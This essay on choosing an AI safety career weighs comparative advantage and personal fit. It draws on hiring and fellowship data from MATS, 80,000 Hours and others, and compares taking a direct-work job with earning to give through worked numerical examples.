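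80,000 Hours also distinguishes relative fit from personal fit. Relative fit is how good someone would be in a role compared with other members of their community, while personal fit compares them with everyone likely to take the job. Relative fit matters more when the community is responsive; otherwise, personal fit and the value of the role are better guides.

### When the group changes

The best person for a role today may not be the best in five years. In 2018, a reader of *Comparative advantage in the talent market* gave an example with three people, C, D and E. C is 50% better than D at operations and 75% better at research. Operations staff are scarce, so C goes into operations and D into research. Then E, who is better than C at operations, joins the community. C should now be doing research, but switching is hard after years in another job.

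Another reader replied that the community would at least have had better operations in the meantime, and that a little modelling might be needed to see which effect was larger. Suppose there is only one operations post. D would produce 2 units a year in it or 1 in research, while C would produce 3 in operations or 1.75 in research. E can produce 3.5 in operations. If E takes the post, whoever held it can't retrain and produces nothing.

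| Period | C starts in operations, D in research | C starts in research, D in operations |
|---|---|---|
| Each year before E arrives | 4 | 3.75 |
| Each year after E arrives | 4.5 | 5.25 |

Starting C in operations gains 0.25 units a year at first but loses 0.75 units a year after E arrives, so it is better only if the years before E's arrival outnumber the years after it by more than three to one. Training for a role just because it is short of people now is therefore risky for someone early in a long career. This assumes C can't switch back. If C could return to research as soon as E arrived, it would be better to start in operations.

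One response to the problem is to compare yourself with the general population, as a stand-in for the future community. 80,000 Hours reasons that a growing community will probably come to resemble the general population. It suggests leaning towards rare skills that you are good at compared with people in general, such as knowledge of biological risks.

Another option is to stay flexible. A reader of *Comparative advantage in the talent market* recalled that the community had been short of web developers, then AI strategy researchers, then operations staff. Nobody can predict such shortages exactly, so a person with broad skills might do best by filling whichever is most urgent.

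Flexibility works less well if everyone chooses it. 80,000 Hours warns that the community would end up with generalists and people earning to give, when it could achieve more with experts in different subjects. People who are already generalists lose the least by staying flexible, since they don't have to give up years of specialist training.

Forecasting is especially hard in AI safety because the work that needs doing changes along with the pool of people who can do it. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reported strong demand for information security specialists but also uncertainty about how long it would last, given what Mythos, an Anthropic model, could already do in cybersecurity. A person training for that work has to predict both who else will apply and what AI systems will be able to do.

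### Trading places across causes

People who disagree about what matters most can still gain by coordinating. *Comparative advantage in the talent market* describes Allison, who thinks animal suffering is the most important problem but has a PhD in machine learning and a background in policy, and Bettina, an economist who used to campaign for farm animals but now thinks AI is vastly more important. Each would do much better work on the other's cause than on her own, so the essay argues that they should swap.

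To see why they might not, suppose each would produce 10 units in the cause that suits her skills and 4 in the cause she prefers.

| Allison works on | Bettina works on | Progress for animals | Progress on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | AI | 4 | 4 |
| AI | Animals | 10 | 10 |
| Animals | Animals | 14 | 0 |
| AI | AI | 0 | 14 |

If Allison cares only about animals and Bettina only about AI, both prefer the swap to working on their own causes. But whatever Bettina does, Allison can add 4 units for animals by working on them herself, and Bettina can do the same for AI. They therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both may refuse to swap and end up with 4 units each instead of 10.

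One reader objected that some people think their cause is far more important than any other. Someone who believes this about reducing risks to the far future may prefer that work even if they would be much better at helping animals. The objection is strong when only one person switches. If Allison moves to AI and Bettina stays in AI, animals lose 4 units and Allison gets nothing she values in return. But the objection fails if they swap causes, because animals then gain 6 units, which Allison values even if she thinks AI safety is worthless.

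Real swaps are hard to arrange and harder to enforce. Allison has to find someone like Bettina, whose skills are about as valuable as her own, and either of them could later change her mind. If Bettina went back to AI after five years, Allison might have lost her chance of a good job in animal welfare. The risk is greater for someone who has built up specialist knowledge than for someone with experience in an area like operations, which is useful in almost any cause.

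The hope in the essay is that people will become more willing to switch causes if the community praises those who work outside their preferred cause. Another reader thought this would only push people towards already popular causes, and recommended switching only as part of an explicit trade on good terms. This reader's advice seems safer for anyone who cares strongly about one cause, because one person's example is unlikely to change a whole community's behaviour.

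Motivation is another obstacle. The essay points out that many effective altruists have switched causes at least once, so their motivation can't be completely fixed. But those people mostly switched because they had changed their minds. One reader who had worked in public health struggled to stay motivated despite thinking the work was valuable. Readers also disagreed about whether operations staff need to believe in a cause as much as researchers do.

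Switching is easier when a person thinks both causes are important. Greg Lewis, a doctor, thinks AI might be a higher priority than pandemics, but Todd reports that Lewis went into public health partly because the community lacked people with his training. He chose a cause he thought might be less important, but where his skills gave him a large advantage.

Donations can also replace a trading partner. A donor could persuade Allison to work on AI by giving to an animal charity, though she would be in an awkward position if the donor later stopped. Or she could take a well-paid AI safety job and donate part of her salary to the animal charity herself, so she wouldn't have to rely on Bettina.

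### Careers the community overlooks

A community can coordinate well and still be wrong about what it needs. Richard Ngo, who then worked in AI safety, makes this criticism of effective altruism in *The career and the community*. He thinks its members are too keen to work at the movement's own organisations straight after university, and that most should spend at least the first few years of their careers building skills, contacts, reputation and savings, usually elsewhere.

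Ngo blames this partly on status. The people who give career advice and hand out grants tend to work at these organisations, and younger members admire them and want to stay in their circle. Each organisation also encourages as many people as possible to apply. The more people apply, the more selective and prestigious the jobs become, and the more others assume the jobs are worth having. Earning to give went out of fashion in a similar way once people decided it was less useful than they had thought, even though nobody prominent had disparaged it. People were responding to one another, but they may have reacted far more strongly than the evidence justified.

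He asks how much worse the sixth-best applicant to a leading grantmaker would be than the fifth-best. If the gap is small, the fifth-best might do more good at a leading think tank, where nobody else would introduce the movement's ideas. For most skills, the best mentors work outside the community, and so do most of the experienced people worth knowing. Someone who becomes a senior executive at the World Bank could influence whole governments, and a new graduate in a well-paid job can donate in the meantime.

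The early years of direct work may be worth little compared with later ones. Ngo guesses that a new graduate takes between six months and two years to become a net benefit to an employer, and that the same person might be more than ten times as valuable after gaining experience elsewhere. He is very unsure of both numbers, and the argument depends heavily on them. He also accepts that some people should go straight into direct work, and that those who leave may gradually lose their commitment.

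The AI safety job market in 2026 supports part of Ngo's case. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that the field has plenty of junior researchers but too few senior people to manage them. Employers looking for senior operations staff often have to choose between experience and commitment to the mission, and Ngo's plan would produce people with both.

But the review also found that moving from business into a senior operations job in AI safety can take enormous effort, partly because many roles require close knowledge of the field. Ngo had expected people to be able to return to direct work when they were ready. Someone who follows his advice should therefore keep up with the research and stay in touch with people in the field while working elsewhere. The plan also takes years, so it suits people who expect the most important work on AI risk to come late enough for them to use their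 experience. Alice already has a senior job and years of experience outside the field, so his argument gives her little reason to wait longer.

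## Personal fit for research, policy and running organisations

Alice has little reason to wait, but she still has to work out which kind of AI safety work she would do well. The nonprofit wants her to test AI models, which would use her programming skills. She might do more good managing its researchers, or advising a government department that has few engineers.

80,000 Hours' *Personal fit* defines personal fit as how productive someone would be in a job over the long term, divided by the average productivity of the other people likely to take it. A person with a fit of 1.5 would get 50% more done than the average of those other people. Relative fit makes the same comparison within the person's own community.

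Fit matters most where output varies widely. 80,000 Hours quotes a study of expert performance which found that the top 10% of contributors in a field make around half of all contributions, while the bottom half make about 15%. Suppose Alice expects to be average in one job and in the top 30% in another, where the top 30% produce twice as much as the average. The second job could be the better choice even if a typical person does nearly twice as much good in the first. But some of the variation is luck, and it is unclear how much of the rest anyone can predict.

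### Dave's best fit is the wrong job

Dave's comparative advantage was in research when there was one useful post in each role, but his personal fit is higher for outreach. With Carlie as the only other candidate, his personal fit is 50% for research and about 57% for outreach.

Likewise, Carlie should do outreach even though research fits her better. She would be twice as productive as Dave in research and 1.75 times as productive in outreach. But if each of them took the job that fitted them best, they would produce 6 units together instead of 8. Fit is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how much the work is worth. Carlie's lead over Dave is 3 units in outreach but only 1 in research.

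Todd's article on comparative advantage offers a formula that includes the value of the work as well as both kinds of fit. 80,000 Hours calls it very rough:

long-term impact = (career capital + role impact) × (personal fit + relative fit)

Career capital means the skills, contacts, reputation and savings that help someone do more good later. Role impact is how much good a typical person does in the job. Fit multiplies both because someone who is bad at a job achieves little in it, however important the job is, and learns little and builds little reputation.

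The second bracket counts a person's ability only once, although both of its terms depend on it. Let q be how productive someone would be in the job, a the average for the other people likely to take it, and b the average for members of the community. Personal fit is q/a and relative fit is q/b, so their sum is q × (1/a + 1/b), and relative fit only adds information about the community. If a and b are equal for every job, adding relative fit doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. If they differ, it favours jobs that the community is bad at.

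Suppose Alice is choosing between an engineering job and an operations job with the same role impact and career capital. In engineering, she would be 1.5 times as productive as other likely candidates, but only 0.8 times as productive as the engineers already in the community. In operations, the figures are 1.1 and 1.4. Her personal fit is better in engineering, but the two figures add up to 2.3 for engineering and 2.5 for operations, so by Todd's formula she should choose operations.

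That answer depends on weighting the two kinds of fit equally. 80,000 Hours keeps personal fit in the formula partly because a community doesn't fully respond to its members' choices. It would make more sense to weight relative fit by r, the community's responsiveness on a scale from 0 to 1, and personal fit by 1 − r. Alice would then score 1.5 − 0.7r in engineering and 1.1 + 0.3r in operations, so she should choose operations only if r is above 0.4.

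Double counting is a bigger danger in the first bracket. Alice might estimate the reputation she herself would gain from a job, which already depends on how good she would be at it, and then multiply that by her fit. To avoid this, she has to use the career capital a typical person would gain in the job and the impact they would have.

The formula also gives Dave the wrong answer. If we leave out career capital and treat Carlie as both his only rival and the rest of his community, his relative fit equals his personal fit. Using Carlie's output as the role impact, Dave scores 2 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 2 for research and 7 × (4/7 + 4/7) = 8 for outreach. Each score is double what he would produce in that role if nobody else adjusted. Relative fit compares him with Carlie in one job at a time, whereas comparative advantage also depends on what she would do instead. Dave could correct the formula by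 setting the role impact of outreach to zero once Carlie has the post, but he would then need to know the best division of roles before he starts.

The formula is still useful for comparing jobs when other people's plans are fairly settled. It leaves out salaries and lost donations, so Alice could use it to choose between two safety jobs, but she would need the rule v > λ(e + w) to compare either one with earning to give.

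### What research employers want

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people AI safety organisations need. Most interviews concerned technical research, where the main shortage was of senior people who could supervise others. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the mentoring gets worse, so an organisation can have money for new staff but nobody to supervise them.

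Hiring a junior researcher takes senior researchers' time as well as money. If a senior researcher would produce 10 units of work a year alone, and supervising a new junior takes a fifth of their time, the junior has to produce more than 2 units a year before the organisation gains anything, even if a donor pays the whole salary. Employers therefore prefer people who can set their own research agenda and contribute immediately. This calculation leaves out the main reason to train juniors, which is that some later become supervisors, but a small organisation may not be able to wait for that.

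Interviewees described research taste as perhaps the most important skill and the hardest to develop. It is the ability to pick a promising question, keep the project to a manageable size and decide what to do next without constant guidance. Alice's career is only partial evidence that she has it. She has finished large projects, but other people may have chosen most of them.

Employers learned the most about candidates from having worked with them or from trusted colleagues who had, and less from credentials, interviews and even publications. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references because professors praise all their students. Relying on people who have worked with the candidate makes sense if research taste only becomes visible over months of working together. It also means a talented outsider can look worse than a less talented person who has worked with somebody the employer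 knows.

At the largest AI companies, safety research is separate from the engineering that puts its results into products. The engineers have to make a model less harmful without making it worse at coding or following instructions. This work takes the skills of a senior software engineer, so it may suit Alice better than research, but the companies mostly fill these jobs with engineers they already employ.

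AI tools were also changing which skills employers wanted. Experienced engineers got more out of the tools because they noticed when generated code was badly designed, while juniors often accepted it. Interviewees expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. Demand in late 2025 was strongest for researchers who could quickly run experiments on an existing agenda, but most of the technical organisations expected people who could start new lines of research to become more valuable within two years. When a reader asked how well the predictions in MATS's previous report, from 2024, had held up, the reply was that nobody had formally checked but they seemed to have pointed in the right direction.

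Twenty-three interviews can give only impressions, and MATS trains researchers for these employers. But MATS mostly trains junior people, so it has little reason to invent a finding that employers struggle to absorb them. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* similarly found that organisations most want people who can lead work independently. BlueDot also concluded that capable outsiders mainly lack context, but that claim deserves more caution because BlueDot recommended its own free course as the remedy.

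### What fellowship admissions show about fit

Most people enter AI safety research through fellowships, which pair them with a mentor for a few months. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found that many of these programmes admit fewer than 3% of applicants. MATS's rate has recently been about 4% to 7%, depending on the year and whether unfinished applications are counted. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, the summer 2026 programme made 126 offers from 2,203 applications, or 5.7%.

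Acceptance rates can be this low even when many applicants could do the work. Suppose 20 out of every 100 applicants would become good researchers, and a programme accepts 3 of those 20 and nobody else. The 97 people it rejects include the other 17, so being rejected lowers a typical applicant's chance of being a good researcher only from 20% to about 17.5%. Real programmes make mistakes in selection, so a rejection is even weaker evidence of poor fit.

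Rejection at an early stage can be more informative. MATS's first stage removed only 9.6% of the summer 2026 applicants, so anyone rejected there was near the bottom by MATS's criteria. But programmes look for different things, so a person who suits one may not suit another. When thousands of people apply, reviewers can spend very little time on each application. Some programmes also admit fewer people than they have room for, which suggests they would rather leave places empty than lower their bar.

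MATS reports that about 80% of its 446 former fellows work in AI safety or security, and that around 10% have co-founded start-ups in the field. These figures don't show how good the fellows are at their work, or how rejected applicants would have done in their place. Employers use fellowships to find staff, so admission itself improves a person's chances of being hired. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also cites a figure of around 80% from a summary of several programmes, but doubts its reliability, especially for short or remote programmes. MATS's 2025 alumni survey doesn't settle the question either, because MATS warns that the 123 respondents chose to take part and were disproportionately successful.

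### How well employers can predict performance

Employers in other fields find it hard to predict who will do well. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives revised estimates of how closely hiring methods correlate with later job performance. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 would mean none. The last column of the table converts each correlation into the chance that the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen candidates is the better worker, assuming scores and performance both follow a bell curve.

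| Hiring method | Correlation with performance | Chance of picking the better of two candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample test | 0.33 | 61% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.07 | 52% |

A coin toss would be right half the time. Employers can do better by combining several methods, though the results vary a lot between workplaces. The low figure for experience is consistent with AI safety organisations' demand for senior people, because those organisations want evidence of good independent work, and years in a job are a poor substitute for it.

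Psychologists disagree about these estimates. People who get hired are more alike than people who apply, which makes a test look less useful than it is, so researchers usually correct for the difference. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier reviews had corrected too much, because they took the size of the correction from studies of applicants and applied it to studies of existing staff. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, object that the new list corrects the estimates for some methods and not others, so its ranking is misleading. The dispute matters a good deal to employers choosing between tests but less to applicants, because even with the older estimate of 0.54 for work samples, an employer would pick the better of two candidates only 68% of the time.

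MATS has data on AI safety researchers in particular. A standard coding test predicted which applicants would get in, but among those admitted, it had almost no relationship with mentors' later ratings in three cohorts (MATS, 2026). MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that all the measured application features together explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three groups of 55 to 67 fellows.

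None of this shows that programming skill is useless to a researcher. A reader of *Yale EA's Fellowship Application Scores Were Not Predictive* explained a similar result with basketball. Professional players are nearly all tall, so height may not predict which of them play best, but teams are still right to recruit tall people. MATS similarly has ratings only for the people it admitted, most of whom could already program well. Mentors' ratings are also an imperfect measure of research, since a mentor who likes a fellow tends to score them highly on everything.

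References from people at AI safety organisations predicted whom MATS would choose better than other kinds of reference did. But they predicted mentors' later ratings only modestly, and mostly repeated information from other parts of the application. This is some reason to doubt that a trusted colleague's recommendation is as informative as employers believe, although the evidence has the same limitation as the coding result.

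MATS has also tried to measure research taste by asking applicants to evaluate an imaginary research project. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that 47% of applicants who exceeded expectations on the test made mentors' lists of preferred candidates, compared with 12% of those who fell below expectations. But the scores may have influenced the mentors, and nobody yet knows whether high scorers do better research. Applicants whom MATS flagged for misusing AI tools scored about as well as the top group.

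A longer trial should reveal more, though there is little direct evidence of how much. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, wrote in reply to *EA-jobs interviews are used by organizations/companies as free labor* that work tests matched its staff's later performance better than its other methods did. Some employers MATS interviewed thought even a three-month fellowship was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who works well under close supervision, while others wanted four-week trials so they could assess four or five times as many people. A four-week trial can show whether someone works well in a particular team, but it may be too short to show whether they choose good problems.

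### Policy experience and other credentials

Policy employers often look for things that a technical career does not provide. MATS's interviewees said many strong technical candidates do not know how government works, including which agencies exist and how Congress differs from the executive branch. They thought people learn much of this only on the job. Successful candidates also have the temperament to build relationships with people who disagree with them and to accept a partial win, while some very good analysts struggle with both.

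Other requirements are formal. The table uses *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* to show what each asset gives someone access to, and adds how far a donor's money could help them acquire it.

| Asset | What it opens | What a donor could do |
|---|---|---|
| Government experience | Jobs that depend on knowing how officials make decisions and whom to approach | Fund a placement, but the experience still takes time |
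| Citizenship | Some jobs in public institutions | Very little |
| Security clearance | Some government jobs | Very little, because a government has to grant it |
| Law or policy degree | Government posts that require one | Pay the fees, but the degree still takes years |
| Living in Washington or Brussels | Most work on US or EU policy | Pay for the move |

In 2025, 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 people who run leading organisations working on AI risk. According to its *Survey results*, general policy experience is important for someone entering an AI policy role, but one to three years is plenty to start having an impact. This experience can include legal work, contributing to public consultations, building relationships and a lot of reading.

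MATS's interviewees set a higher standard, since they doubted that anyone could learn how government works from reading alone. The survey summary doesn't give the number of leaders who held each view. One to three years may be enough for a first policy job but not to lead a team. BlueDot's profile of a policy lead describes someone who has worked directly with government, has a strong network there, and has often turned technical research into clear memos.

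The leaders had most trouble finding great chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who understand AI. The European Union has hundreds of millions of citizens, but few of them know much about AI risk, so citizenship matters here only when combined with an understanding of AI.

A donor can offer a higher salary, which may bring someone with the right background into the field. But if nearly everyone suitable already works in AI safety, higher salaries mostly move people between organisations. Donors usually cannot raise salaries for government jobs. Even with plenty of money, it takes years for someone new to become qualified.

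Eligibility rules can change who should take a job. Suppose a Brussels organisation has a $90,000-a-year post that only an EU citizen can hold. Irene is eligible, and could donate $40,000 a year if she earned to give instead. Jack would do the work equally well and could donate only $10,000 a year, but he is American. If both were eligible, Jack should take the post and Irene should earn to give. But Jack is ineligible and nobody else suitable has applied, so if Irene earns to give, the post stays empty and the field has $130,000 a year for other work, from her donation and the unspent salary. She should take the job if her work there would do more good than that money.

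In the rule v > λ(e + w), Irene's citizenship raises v for work that would not happen without her, but not for jobs that Jack could also hold. Some credentials also raise e. A former regulator, for instance, may earn far more as a corporate lobbyist, so it isn't safe to assume that everyone with government experience should do direct work.

The advantage can also disappear. If one to three years of experience is enough, people who start in government now could eliminate a shortage of junior policy staff by the end of the decade. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that several hundred people a year already finish policy and governance fellowships. Fluent Mandarin takes longer to learn, so a shortage of Mandarin speakers may last longer. Alice has no policy background, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites unpublished data suggesting that employers want people who combine technical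 and policy knowledge. Two years in a government technology office could therefore make her more valuable than another two years in software would, if she could tolerate the work.

### When a good researcher should manage

Some people who could do research would achieve more by helping other researchers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* singles out research managers as particularly hard to find. They keep projects on track, support junior staff and take over some supervision from senior researchers, and they can do this well without being great researchers themselves.

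Suppose an organisation has four senior researchers who each spend 40% of their time supervising. Kim, who is considering a job there, would be half as productive as one of them at research. As a research manager, she could take over half of their supervision, freeing 20% of each researcher's working year. That adds up to 0.8 of a senior researcher, compared with the 0.5 she would add by doing research. Kim should manage, even if she is a better researcher than most people who apply for research jobs.

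The result assumes that Kim supervises as well as the people she replaces and that they spend the time she frees on research. It also applies only to the first manager or two. Once Kim handles the routine supervision, another manager would have less to take over, and the organisation might do better to hire a researcher.

Senior operations staff can have a similar effect. A head of operations who builds a working payroll and hiring process may let an organisation hire several more researchers, while a vacancy can stop it growing. Openings for generalists, who do this kind of organisational work, seem to attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. That evidence is anecdotal, but it is consistent with the survey of 38 leaders, in which chiefs of staff were among the hardest people to hire.

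Pay and status may be worsening the shortage of leaders. In most companies, people compete to become managers because managers earn more and have more prestige. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues that AI safety rewards technical researchers at least as well as people who run organisations, even though leaders carry more risk and responsibility. Most people also enter the field through programmes that select for research ability. When a leader leaves, a researcher with no particular talent for management may take over out of duty. Somebody who would enjoy running an organisation and doesn't mind the lower status may therefore have a comparative advantage in it, even with only average management skills.

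Employers may also be searching too narrowly. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says there are almost no pools of experienced fieldbuilders outside AI safety and effective altruism. Its author later explained that such people exist, but there is no obvious place to recruit them. A reader disagreed, saying that the environmental, labour and religious movements have spent decades recruiting and organising people. The reader added that tens of thousands of people do this work and many of their networks are on sites like LinkedIn. If the reader is right, an experienced union organiser could be an excellent fit for fieldbuilding but never hear about the job.

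Some good researchers should stay in research even though the field needs managers. MATS concluded that training people who can set new research agendas may be worth more than training people to work on existing ones. A researcher who can set new agendas would give up much more by managing than someone who carries out other people's ideas well and enjoys helping colleagues do the same.

### Cheap tests before giving up a salary

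Even employers predict performance poorly, so people are unlikely to settle whether they fit a role by thinking harder about their own abilities. 80,000 Hours' *How to get good at something useful* recommends a series of tests, starting with the quickest. Alice could spend two to five hours reading about a career and asking an AI model what the job is like. She could then talk to someone who does it and to a friend who knows her well, for two hours each. In another 20 hours, she could talk to three more people in the field and read a book or two. All of this would take less than 30 hours, and she wouldn't have to tell her employer.

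Alice can get more from the conversations by asking people which traits make someone successful in the job, and then how she compares. People who have hired for the role are the best to ask. 80,000 Hours suggests averaging at least five opinions, since any one person may be wrong, and comparing yourself with people who have similar experience. If Alice has been doing research for three months, her rate of improvement is probably a better guide to her prospects than her current ability.

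The next step is a project that takes one to four weeks. For research, she could choose a small question about how a current model behaves, try to answer it and publish the result. Choosing the question herself would test her research taste, which a set exercise might not. For policy, she could write a response to a public consultation and ask someone who has worked in government to criticise it. For operations, she could organise an event or sort out a small charity's accounts. The leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey strongly recommended doing such work in public, because it shows employers what a person can do.

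If she works on the project with somebody established in the field and it goes well, she will also have a colleague who can recommend her. Research employers value such a recommendation more than any other evidence.

Applying for jobs and fellowships also tests fit, though it takes time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) recorded spending 22 hours on an application to MATS: 4 on the general form, 13 on applications to particular mentors, 2 on a coding test and 3 on a work test. MATS did not make an offer, but yeedrag found that other fellowships asked similar questions, so much of the writing could be reused. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* arranges fellowships in a grid by the preparation they require and whether they cover research, policy or generalist work. The placements are rough, but they could help someone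 like Alice avoid applying only to the most competitive research programmes.

A full-time fellowship costs much more. The autumn 2026 fellowship at MATS lasted ten weeks and paid $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals and travel. At a salary of $300,000, ten weeks of unpaid leave would cost Alice about $58,000 before tax, and the stipend would replace only about $11,500 of that. She would also donate about $17,000 less if she normally gave $90,000 a year. That is expensive for a test, but far cheaper than resigning and finding out a year later that she dislikes research. A four-week work trial would cost her at most about $23,000 in salary, and it would let an employer see her do the job.

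## Comparing a hire with a donation

After a four-week trial, the nonprofit would have a fair idea of how good Alice is at testing AI models. She would still have to compare that work with the $75,000 a year in donations that the field would lose if she took the job. Alice can only guess at λ, the value of a marginal dollar, but the nonprofit's director knows roughly what more money would buy and can directly compare hiring her with receiving a donation.

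### The indifference question

80,000 Hours suggests asking an employer whether they would rather have you work there or have you donate $x a year. The x at which the employer has no preference is a rough measure of what your work is worth to the organisation. Suppose Alice starts at $50,000 a year and the director would rather hire her, but at $400,000 the director would rather have the donation. She tries a few amounts in between, and the director has no preference at $200,000.

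They need to agree on what happens to her salary. The nonprofit pays $150,000 a year if Alice works there and keeps that money if she doesn't, so a director who is indifferent at $200,000 thinks her work is worth $350,000 of other spending. In symbols, v − λw = λx, so v = λ(x + w). Putting this into the rule v > λ(e + w) removes both λ and the salary, which leaves:

x > e

If a dollar does as much good at the nonprofit as anywhere else, Alice should take the job, because the director's figure of $200,000 is well above the $75,000 in donations she would give up. But if she knew of an organisation that could do three times as much good with each dollar, her $75,000 would do as much good there as $225,000 would at the nonprofit, and she should earn and donate instead.

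The director also has a reason to name a high figure. The nonprofit gets Alice's work if she joins, but if she earns money to donate instead, she may give it to someone else. Christiano would rather ask the employer about the next person it could hire, because the employer can describe that person without guessing what the candidate might earn elsewhere.

The calculation so far assumes that the post would stay empty without Alice. 80,000 Hours recommends also asking how good the next-best candidate is and what that person would do if they didn't get the job.

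### Replaceability

A worker is replaceable to the extent that the next-best candidate would have produced the same output. MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, imagines Sophie, a graduate who could work for a charity on $50,000 a year or earn $150,000 elsewhere and donate $100,000 of it. At the charity, she would save ten lives a week. But many people want charity jobs, so if she turns this one down, a slightly less efficient worker might take it and save nine. By working there, she would then save only one extra life a week. She is much harder to replace as a donor, because whoever takes the higher-paid job instead will probably give little away.

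MacAskill guessed that a typical graduate could make 40 times as much difference by donating as by working at a charity. The donations would pay for two charity workers, each at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one the graduate would have joined. That gives a factor of 20, which doubles to 40 because half of the graduate's own charity work would have happened anyway.

The factor of ten disappears if the graduate can work at one of the better charities, as Alice can. Pay also matters, because Alice's $75,000 donation would cover only half of the nonprofit's $150,000 salary. If half of her work would happen without her, taking the job and donating each add half a worker.

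The argument also depends on a good supply of applicants, which would make Alice easy to replace and mean her donation could pay for another hire. If hardly anyone else could do her job, she is hard to replace, and there may be nobody to hire with the money.

80,000 Hours once relied heavily on replaceability but later gave it less weight. Its *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) advises people to ask an employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them, and notes that someone with good personal fit is probably not especially replaceable. It also warns that nobody can be confident that replaceability makes a job's impact small without a much more detailed analysis.

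### A chain of three people

MacAskill's comparison goes no further than the replacement, but the replacement may have to leave another useful job. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, calls this the iteration effect, because each person who moves can leave a gap for someone else to fill.

Suppose the nonprofit's next-best candidate is Leo, and the director would be indifferent between hiring him and receiving $140,000 a year. If Alice takes the job, Leo will manage researchers at another safety organisation. If Leo goes to the nonprofit, Maya will leave a software company and take that management job. The table gives the yearly value of what each person would do, after subtracting salaries and treating all donated dollars as equally useful.

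| Person | If Alice takes the job | If Alice earns to give |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | $200,000 (testing) | $75,000 (extra donations) |
| Leo | $120,000 (managing) | $140,000 (testing) |
| Maya | $30,000 (donations) | $90,000 (managing) |
| Total | $350,000 | $305,000 |

Alice should take the job because doing so adds $120,000 in total, more than the $75,000 she would otherwise donate. Her own output is worth $200,000, which is $60,000 more than Leo's would be in the same job. Her decision also puts Leo in the management job, where he is worth $30,000 more than Maya, and lets Maya keep donating $30,000. If Alice compared herself only with Leo, she would count just the first $60,000 and wrongly conclude that she should earn and donate instead.

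How much Alice adds by taking the job depends heavily on what Leo would do instead. If he would leave the field and donate nothing, she adds only $60,000. But if he would be worth $160,000 in a different job that nobody else could fill, she adds $220,000 by freeing him to take it, which is more than her own output.

Alice will probably never hear of Maya, but the director may know whether Leo has another offer in AI safety. In this example, that information is enough to change the decision. Even if Maya would do the management job as well as Leo, Alice's choice would still add $90,000.

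### What organisations said their hires were worth

In 2017 and 2018, 80,000 Hours asked leaders of effective altruism organisations a version of the indifference question. Both samples included people from AI safety organisations, but also from groups working on poverty and animal welfare.

80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) surveyed 38 people. About two dozen of them said how much money they would have needed to be indifferent about a typical recent hire being unavailable to anyone for a further three years. In the next survey, 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), the question was about a recent hire "having to stop working for you or anyone for the next 3 years". Of the 37 respondents, 27 answered it for senior hires and 26 for junior ones.

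A third survey, Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, separated the value of getting the best candidate from the value of filling the post. Its 25 respondents were again from effective altruism organisations.

| Survey | What the money would compensate for | Junior hire | Senior hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 (median) | Losing a recent hire for three years | $250,000 | $1 million |
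| 2018 (median) | Losing a recent hire for three years | $450,000 | $3 million |
| 2024 (mean) | Getting the second choice instead of the first | $89,000 | $455,000 |
| 2024 (mean) | Leaving the post empty | $272,000 | $1.45 million |

The older figures are lump sums for three years, so the 2018 medians come to $150,000 a year for a junior hire and $1 million a year for a senior one.

The 2024 answers are closer to what Alice needs because they compare the hire with the next-best candidate. For both junior and senior posts, hiring the first choice instead of the second was worth about a third as much as filling the post at all, so the second choice would have provided about two-thirds of the value on average. Rethink Priorities gave no time period, but if a hire stays for three years, the first choice's advantage is about $30,000 a year for a junior post and $152,000 for a senior one. Alice's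 $75,000 falls between these figures, so her choice could depend on whether the nonprofit wants her for a junior or senior post.

None of these surveys covers AI safety organisations alone. The closest is a 2018 question about how much Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, should pay to add one more person to the community. The median of 18 answers was $2.5 million for someone able to get a technical safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the median for AI strategy research was $1.43 million. These sums were for the new person's whole career and are far too old to guide a decision now.

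In 2021, Todd wrote that he would typically prefer a strong hire in certain roles to another donor giving $400,000–$4 million a year, though he said this varied hugely with fit. Money seemed plentiful at the time. 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021) estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism, $16.5 billion of it from the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed the following year.

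### Why the figures are unreliable

Leaders may overvalue people they have already chosen. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019), most respondents seem to have thought about the question for only a couple of minutes. Losing a colleague is easier to picture than how the team would adapt or what it could do with a few hundred thousand dollars. Between 2017 and 2018, the median for senior hires tripled while the average fell from $8.2 million to $7.4 million, which suggests that the answers were very noisy. Leaders might also give figures that are too low, either to avoid discouraging donors or because they forget that a junior hire could later become a manager.

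The answers are also about different kinds of people. A typical recent hire has already been selected and trained, so the next hire will probably be worth less. Todd's remark was about strong hires in particular roles. In the same year, 80,000 Hours guessed that the labour of effective altruists in general was worth $50,000–$500,000 a year each, which is an eighth of Todd's range at both ends. Someone who applied his figure to an ordinary job would greatly overestimate the value of direct work.

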